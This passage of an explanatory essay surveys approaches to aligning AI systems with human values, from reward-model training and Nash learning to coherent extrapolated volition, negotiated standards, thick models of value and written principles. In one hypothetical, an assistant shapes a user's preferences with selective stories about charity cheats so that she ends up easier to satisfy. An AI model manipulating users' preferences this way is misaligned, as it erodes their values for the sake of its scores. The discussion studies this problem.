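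Gölz and colleagues also prove that ordinary reward-model training can do no worse than the square of the formula above, provided nothing forces the trained chatbot to stay similar to the original one.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Limit for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers do keep the chatbot similar to the original, so the limit no longer holds. Suppose most raters love reply C, slightly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B alone. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, A and B usually lose, but B can win slightly more often because the minority prefers it to C, so the reward model scores B above A. If the original chatbot almost never produces C, training cannot move it far towards C and moves it towards B instead, which hardly anyone wants. In such cases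 the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare it has no limit.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this. It looks for a chatbot whose replies raters would choose at least half the time over those of any other permitted chatbot. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the values in the middle column of the table, even when the chatbot has to stay similar to the original. These worst-case results show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help, but they don't show how much average utility today's chatbots lose.

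### Asking how much people care

Developers could also ask raters how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always find the best chatbot if it learns only which replies people prefer. Their theorem concerns one developer's preferences across different requests, not disagreement between people. For example, one chatbot might avoid a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while another improves the style of two other answers by 0.2 units each. The second chatbot wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall.

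The noisy-choice model would not reveal which preference is stronger, because raters almost always choose correct spelling over a spelling mistake and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other. Five raters answered for each of more than 25,000 pairs, which took them about 6–10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on these answers predicted the amounts in new comparisons with 56% less error than one trained on choices alone. Chatbots trained with these answers also did better on standard tests. The raters did not actually have to pay, so we cannot be sure they would have paid these amounts.

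With several raters, the method also has to compare the strength of different people's preferences. A rich person may offer $5 for something she hardly cares about, and a poor person may offer $1 for something he badly needs. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's answers by how much they typically vary. With one rater, this changes only the unit and not which chatbot is best, but with several it can change the winner, as multiplying Ines's numbers by 10 did. If B's supporters in the grants example care about most questions five times as much as A's supporters do, the adjustment removes exactly the difference that made B better on average, but it preserves much of that difference if they care unusually strongly about the grants.

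### Those who make no comparisons

Measuring strength of preference helps only those whose preferences the developers measure. Suppose B's supporters make up 40% of the chatbot's users but only 10% of its raters. Among the raters, A has an average utility of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and B has 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Even if the developers measured every rater's feelings perfectly, they would choose A, although B is better for their users. They could correct this by giving B's supporters more weight, but only if they knew which users were underrepresented among the raters.

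Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of teaching slides, uses a hypothetical AI assistant to show how such gaps can grow. The assistant helps academics review each other's papers and learns mostly from people who write long reviews. A professor with a light teaching load writes 800 words, and an overworked postdoc writes 400 at midnight. The system treats length as a sign of expertise, learns the professor's style, and becomes less useful to the postdoc. She stops using it, so it gets even less data about people like her. The slides recommend collecting a minimum amount of data from each group, which costs more for the same overall accuracy.

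Animals cannot take part at all. Russell's proposal covers only human preferences, so animals count only to the extent that people care about them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot where to buy eggs, and choosing the cheapest farm benefits the user by 1 unit but harms its hens by 20. If users give the hens' welfare an altruism weight of 0.02, their concern for the hens offsets only 0.4 units of the benefit, and they will rate the cheaper farm higher. If the hens' welfare counted fully, the harm to them would far outweigh the user's benefit. Like Bob's dog Rosko, the hens depend on someone else's concern for them. If designers excluded all external preferences, as Dworkin and later Harsanyi suggested, the system would give the hens' welfare no weight.

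Russell compares humans, relative to rats and bacteria, to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary person who enjoys things so intensely that a utilitarian would give him everything. He says this is why we pay little attention to what rats and bacteria want when we make public policy. The comparison might justify giving a rat's preferences less weight than a person's, but not ignoring them. We would also need evidence about how much rats can suffer, which we can't get by asking people which of two replies they prefer.

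Future people cannot rate anything either, though we can predict some of their preferences, such as a preference for clean water. The greater difficulty is that our decisions affect who will exist. Suppose one climate policy would lead to a world of 10 billion people with a welfare of 8 each, and another to a world of 30 billion with a welfare of 3 each. The second world has more total welfare (90 billion against 80 billion) but a lower average. Russell thinks we need to work out how to compare such worlds before machines recommend policies that change population size. A machine could avoid the comparison by consulting only people alive now, but then the welfare of future people, like that of the hens, would count only as far as people alive now care about it.

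## What AI systems could learn instead of present preferences

A system that aims at what people want now will neglect hens and future generations as much as people do now. It may also serve wishes based on mistakes. Researchers have proposed that AI systems aim instead at what people would want on reflection, at standards that people could agree on, at the values behind people's preferences, or at moral truth. Each proposal would lead a system to give some weight to other people's welfare, but for a different reason.

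### What humanity would want if it knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea of idealised preferences from one person to everybody in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An online reference article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes roughly what an extremely capable AI system would do under his proposal:

1. It would predict what each person now alive would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, had considered all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control.
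2. It would act on these predicted wishes only to the extent that most people would want the same things.

LessWrong's summary, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes two more conditions: that we "were more the people we wished we were" and that we "had grown up farther together". According to Arbital, the proposal is only for developers who are extremely confident that they can give a system such a complicated aim.

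Under this proposal, a stranger's wishes count even if the system's owner doesn't care about strangers. Many people would presumably also wish others well after reflection. Maya's indifference to the man with the suitcase would have little effect, because her wishes would be one set among billions.

Michael Smith's account of value required all fully rational people to agree, so one ideally coherent Caligula was enough to defeat it. Yudkowsky requires only most people to agree, so Caligula would be outnumbered, but the outcome then depends heavily on how many people count as "most". Suppose we knew what share of humanity would want each of the following on reflection (the percentages are invented).

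| What the system could do | Share who would want it | If 51% is enough | If it takes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent torture | 98% | It acts | It acts |
| Ban a minority's religious festival | 60% | It acts | It does nothing |
| End factory farming | 55% | It acts | It does nothing |

With these numbers, any threshold low enough to help the hens would also ban the festival. Hostility to the festival might disappear if people knew more, but the definition doesn't guarantee this or exclude antisocial preferences. A threshold high enough to prevent the majority from imposing its wishes would not help the hens.

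The conditions also lack a standard for deciding which wishes about oneself count as wishes to be better. Suppose a trader wishes he were less soft-hearted because pity costs him money. If we imagine him as more the person he wishes he were, we imagine him caring less about other people. We could reply that Yudkowsky did not have this kind of improvement in mind, but we would need such a standard to rule it out.

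### When the system changes what people want

Yudkowsky's system would predict how people's preferences would change under ideal conditions. A personal assistant that someone uses every day for years might itself change that person's preferences. Micah Carroll and co-authors examined this problem in 2024, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, draw on that work.

Suppose Dina wants to spend her Saturdays volunteering at a food bank. Her AI assistant could help her find a place. Or it could show her so many stories about people who cheat charities that she stops caring about strangers, and then recommend games to fill her weekends. The numbers show how well each plan would satisfy her.

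| | By the preferences she has now | By the preferences she would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Help her volunteer | 6 | 6 |
| Put her off strangers and entertain her | 1 | 9 |

If the developers rate the assistant by how satisfied Dina is at the end of the year, the second plan scores higher, even if nobody intended that. A person who cares only about her own weekend is often easier to satisfy than one who also cares whether strangers have enough to eat. The assistant would do slowly what Zinke's preference adjustment machine does at once.

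Scoring the assistant by Dina's present preferences would rule out the second plan, but it could also discourage changes that people would welcome. Suppose Maya would come to care about strangers if she got to know an elderly neighbour, and would be glad of the change. At the moment she would rather practise the piano. An assistant that served only her present preferences would have a reason to keep her away from the neighbour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that aiming at current preferences can also lead a system to manipulate people.

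We could count both Dina's present and later preferences. If they count equally, helping her volunteer scores 12 and putting her off strangers scores 10. If the later ones count three times as much, because she will have them for longer, helping her volunteer scores 24 and putting her off strangers scores 28. Weighing the two sets of preferences raises the same problem as comparing Ines with Joel, except that both sets belong to one person.

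Idealising preferences helps when people change their minds because they have learned something. If the stories about cheats were false, a well-informed Dina would ignore them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences also drift, adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and change because people choose a new way of life. After such changes, people's preferences may be no better informed than before. To protect Dina without preventing Maya from changing, developers would have to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report Carroll's conclusion that it is not obvious how to do so.

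### Standards that suit the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferentist approach" for the usual view that AI systems should satisfy human preferences. They think each system should instead follow standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant would try to be a good assistant.

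They argue that chatbot developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Developers ask raters which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater who finds rude replies funny can still mark the polite one as better. Her answer is evidence about a standard and may not match what she would prefer to read.

On this account, a good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one part of her life applies to another. When she faces a hard choice between options she cannot easily compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the decision to her. It gives her deeper values more weight than some of her immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people. If someone wants to hurt a colleague out of anger, the assistant might try to dissuade him and might refuse to carry out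 the harm.

The job therefore includes concern for others, whatever the user wants. This could help us choose between Russell's loyal robot, which would delay a plane for its owner, and his impartial one, which would leave for Somalia to help people there instead of making her dinner. A standard for household robots might be to serve the owner, never harm anyone else for her benefit, and help a stranger when this barely inconveniences her. Such a robot would make Harriet's dinner, refuse to delay the plane, and carry the man's suitcase.

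Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give practical reasons not to build one system that maximises the satisfaction of everybody's preferences. No computer could plan a whole economy around billions of people's wishes, and no company or government able to build such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. Whoever built it would gain enormous power and might impose their own values on everybody else. Standards are easier to learn than billions of preferences, and the public can argue about them.

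Negotiated standards need not follow the majority. Even if most users would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. When developers collect judgements about abusive language, they could give more weight to the people it targets, who are likely to know more about its effects.

One objection is that people may not agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow standards that people *would* agree on, which would also save most of the effort of negotiating. They add that where a system hardly affects people outside the group using it, each group can run its own system. They also expect people to agree more easily on some standards than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

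The first reply depends on where the imaginary negotiators start. In Nash's bargaining problem, each person's share depends on what she could secure alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want either a fair starting point or standards that nobody could reasonably reject, and they lean towards the second. Both requirements protect the weak better than Gauthier's or Binmore's bargains do, but they rely on judgements about what is fair or reasonable, which do not follow from what the negotiators want. Hens and future people also still need somebody to represent them, and somebody has to decide how strongly that representative should press their interests.

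Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participation in real negotiations also puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values. The results may then depend on whether a community has the institutions to do this, which could make existing inequalities worse.

### An experiment on compromise

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreement over adding up people's preferences, and some evidence suggests that many people do too. In a study by Moore and colleagues, people preferred health proposals with the largest product of benefits to those with the largest sum. The researchers call the first choice contractualist and the second utilitarian.

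Each question described three proposals and how much each would benefit three groups of 33 people. The benefit was a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or extra years of life. In the main set of questions, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. Participants chose the "best compromise". Some saw only numbers, while others also saw a bar chart in which the largest area marked the largest sum, a three-dimensional chart in which the largest volume marked the largest product, or both charts.

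For each version, the researchers collected 216 answers to questions on which the two rules disagreed and 132 to questions on which they agreed. Someone choosing at random would pick each proposal a third of the time.

| What participants saw | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum | Chose the other proposal | Chose the proposal both rules favoured, when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
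| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

The area chart should have made people more likely to favour the sum, but 76% of answers still favoured the product. People who saw only numbers seem to have found the questions difficult, since they often missed the best proposal even when both rules ranked it first. Participants also preferred the product to a rule based only on the worst-off group, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, except where the penalty made the two rules agree.

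It is less clear that these people were rejecting utilitarianism. As Moore and colleagues note, maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. For example, the logarithms add up to 9.2 for savings of $1, $101 and $101, and to 11.8 for savings of $51, $51 and $51. Someone could therefore choose the equal savings because she adds up people's welfare and thinks the first few dollars make the most difference to it. This explanation seems less natural when the benefit is extra years of life.

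The participants were all adults in the United States, and they might have answered differently if asked what ought to happen rather than which compromise was best. They were also judging other people's gains, so the results do not show what they would accept if they had to give something up themselves.

The choice of rule matters more in some settings than in others. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing collections of moral questions. The rules gave different answers on about 15% of nearly 99,000 everyday dilemmas, but on fewer than 1% of cases in the Moral Machine, a study of what self-driving cars should do in accidents.

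### The reasons behind a preference

Suppose a system learned only that Ada, Bill and Cora all preferred to help the old man with his flooded cellar. It could not predict which of them would go home if he ran out of money. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should use "thick models of value", which would represent why people prefer things and how their values support one another.

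They compare a thick model of value to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone should say. The model would restrict what counts as a value without deciding which values people should hold. It should be able to distinguish love, responsibility and community from passing fads and addictions. Suppose a lonely man spends every evening scrolling through strangers' photographs. A system that learns from his clicks will infer that he wants more photographs, while one with a model of what friendship involves might suggest that he ring his brother.

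Reasons also matter when people disagree. Suppose one group ranks free speech above limits on harmful speech, and another ranks them the other way round. This looks like a difference in taste if we know only the rankings, but once we know that the first group cares about discovering the truth and the second about human dignity, we can ask whether some rule would protect both. Similarly, Edelman and colleagues argue that a record of preferences would represent the rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change, because it would omit the reasons that made the change an improvement.

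They think idealised preferences already depend on judgements of this kind. An economist who ignores choices people make because of addiction has to decide which other conditions distort choice. Even finding out what someone values requires a theory of values. To find out whether a woman cares about integrity, we might ask whether she would tell a painful truth or keep a promise under pressure, but we wouldn't know to ask this unless we already understood what integrity was.

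In a thick model, concern for others could appear directly, as a promise someone means to keep or a norm that a community shares. But its designers need a test for which values are genuine. Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for values that most people would recognise as legitimate. A persecutor may sincerely say that he is protecting his community and acting responsibly, and most of his neighbours may agree. If the designers exclude his reasons anyway, they rely on a moral judgement about his victims. Harsanyi faced the same difficulty when he excluded antisocial preferences.

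Edelman and colleagues say thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. Some of their examples are aspirations, such as an assistant that infers that a user asking about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

### Written principles and who supplies them

Some developers already give chatbots written principles. In a method called Constitutional AI, a chatbot criticises its own replies using a list of principles, called a constitution, and rewrites them. The developers then train it on the revised replies and on an AI system's comparisons between replies. OpenAI's Model Spec also describes in ordinary language how the company's models should behave.

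With written principles, the weight that a chatbot gives to third parties depends largely on what its developers write and how the chatbot interprets it. A principle such as "respect human autonomy" does not settle what to do when a user's plan would restrict somebody else's autonomy, and it does not cover animals such as hens. Developers can write principles without taking a position on objective value, at least in easy cases. One developer might forbid a chatbot to help with fraud because she believes that everyone has an objective reason not to harm others, and another might do so because he is afraid of lawsuits. They would disagree about cases that neither had foreseen, because she would consider harm to people while he would consider only what a court would punish.

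Edelman and colleagues object that vague principles often fail in new situations, so developers have to keep patching them. For example, an AI moderator that follows a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming those words. People can also add slogans to a list of principles without anyone working out what they mean.

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a list of principles from what many people say, rather than leave the list to developers. They argue that choices alone are a poor source of principles. In one of their examples, a user types a sentence with two nonsense words, and a rater prefers the longer of two polite replies. She explained in writing that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive, particularly because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. From her choice alone, we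 might have guessed that she wanted more detail.

Their method has four steps:

1. A language model turns each person's written reasons or values into general principles.
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. The researchers score the summaries and keep the best.

Five of the ten principles in the researchers' final list came from raters' reasons for preferring particular replies, and the researchers scored these by how well they predicted raters' choices. The other five came from a survey that asked people what principles AI should follow in general. For comparison, the researchers produced a second list of ten from the raters' choices alone.

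When 51 people compared the two lists for their own use, 41 preferred the one based on reasons and general values. Forty preferred it for governing AI in the United States, and 43 thought it had a stronger moral basis. But when another 50 people judged principles one at a time, without seeing the full lists, they were about equally willing to accept principles from either list and rated those based on choices alone as slightly fairer.

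The experiment does not show that reasons made the difference, because only one list drew on the general survey. The survey may be more useful than the raters' reasons for learning about people's concern for others. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey answers but only 0.7% of the raters' reasons, and words related to safety appeared in 10.7% and 2.5%. Someone comparing two answers about cookery has little reason to mention discrimination. A system that learned only from reasons people give during ordinary use might therefore learn a lot about the tone they prefer but very little about their concern for strangers.

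Bell and colleagues also trained a small language model on each list and gave both versions 100 requests designed to provoke harmful replies. They judged that 11% of replies from the version trained on the list based on reasons and general values contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other version. The two versions performed about equally on standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

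People's stated reasons can also mislead. Participants who avoided learning whether their choice would hurt someone might say afterwards that they only wanted the extra dollar. Bell and colleagues accept that several lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well. They regard their own list as a draft and think developers should check it with the people it would affect before using it.

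### Asking a machine to find out what is good

Developers could instead tell a system to investigate what is good and act on what it finds. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss instructions of this kind, such as "follow whatever values the true moral theory endorses". A system that discovers that universal benevolence is true will give strangers' welfare full weight, whatever its users want. But if rational egoism is true, the system might conclude that Maya has no reason to carry the suitcase.

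One reason to consider this approach is that evolution may have distorted some of our moral beliefs. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that evolution's influence on the belief in egoism discredits it, and others have argued the same about the belief that animals matter less than humans. If the argument about animals is right, a chatbot that learns from human ratings will copy a prejudice.

Dale and Saad emphasise that such arguments are controversial and do not claim that they succeed, but they think the arguments matter for every kind of target. People might change their preferences if they learned where those preferences came from. Designers might decide to leave out preferences that come from hostility to outsiders, or to include the preferences of animals and digital minds.

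Aiming at moral truth would not necessarily solve the problem. If evolution has made all our moral judgements unreliable, then our judgement that a machine should follow the true moral theory is unreliable too. Saying that values depend on human attitudes does not fully avoid the problem either. Evolution may have led us to find that philosophical claim plausible, and people's attitudes might change once they had reflected on how they came to have them.

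A capable system might also act on a bad argument. If developers hide evolutionary arguments from it during training, it may encounter them later and change its values. If they train it to accept some of these arguments, it may accept too many. For example, it might reject prejudice against other species as tribalism, and then conclude that people should not care more about their friends and families than about strangers. Dale and Saad therefore think it safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, since people can correct many missed improvements later but might not survive a serious mistake.

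They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all members agreed. To test one, developers might create three versions of a language model, such as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. They would show all three fabricated evidence that people believe early death is bad only because they evolved to believe it. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist, and one vote against would be enough to stop the killing.

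This design works best when doing nothing is safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that it would not suit combat or motorway driving. It would also be a poor way to decide whether to rescue a drowning child, because a single member who saw no reason to help could prevent the rescue. Somebody also has to choose the members, which again raises the question of whose values count.

The more basic objection to a machine that looks for moral truth is that we could not check its answers. We can see whether a chess program wins, but we have no similar test of whether a hen's pain matters as much as a person's. Dale and Saad point out that experts disagree about evolutionary arguments, so developers have no accepted set of correct responses to train a system on. A system could check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but disputes are usually about the premises.

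Suppose we think a startling moral claim has a 5% chance of being true, and a system that classifies such claims correctly nine times out of ten classifies it as true. We should then raise our estimate to about 32%, since 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and 0.045 is about 32% of the total. That would be useful, but we could not measure the system's accuracy without a list of correct answers to compare with its own. Answers that matched ours might reproduce our mistakes, and we could not easily tell whether an answer that differed was a discovery or an error.

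### Preferences as evidence and as a safeguard

Preferences are easier to check. If an assistant books Joel a window seat, he can tell it that he wanted the aisle. Dale and Saad note that social scientists have established methods for measuring preferences, and that it may be fine for an assistant to follow its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user. They do not think this justifies letting one person's preferences guide a system that could shape humanity's whole future.

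Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not want developers to ignore preferences either. They think people form preferences on the basis of their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about all of these. The man at the station probably knows better than any machine whether he would be better off with help. His wish for help is good evidence that it would benefit him, even if the wish is not what makes helping him worthwhile. A sadist's wish is also evidence, but it is mainly evidence about the sadist and does not show that his victim's pain would be good for anyone else.

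Preferences can also protect people from those who claim to know what is good for them. Carlsmith's Johnny Appleseed gives apple trees to farmers who want cherry trees. He would be more dangerous if he had a powerful machine and believed that it had proved the value of apples. A rule against systems forcing supposed benefits on competent adults who refuse them would protect the farmers even if the proof were wrong. This gives preferences a more limited role than in preference utilitarianism, because the farmers could refuse the apple trees but could not demand that the machine hurt their neighbours, however strongly they wanted it to.

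The rule needs a justification of its own, because some people would prefer a machine that overruled others for their own good. Someone who believes in objective reasons might defend it by saying that everyone has a reason to respect other people's control over their own lives. Someone who doesn't might point out that almost everyone fears having another person's ideals forced on them, so almost everyone would gain from the rule.

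It offers little to those who cannot refuse anything, such as a hen put in a cage or people who will live in 300 years with the waste we bury. But their preferences can still be evidence of what matters to them. If a hen repeatedly squeezes through a narrow gap to reach a patch of earth where she can scratch, a system can infer that scratching matters to her, whether or not anyone who buys eggs cares.
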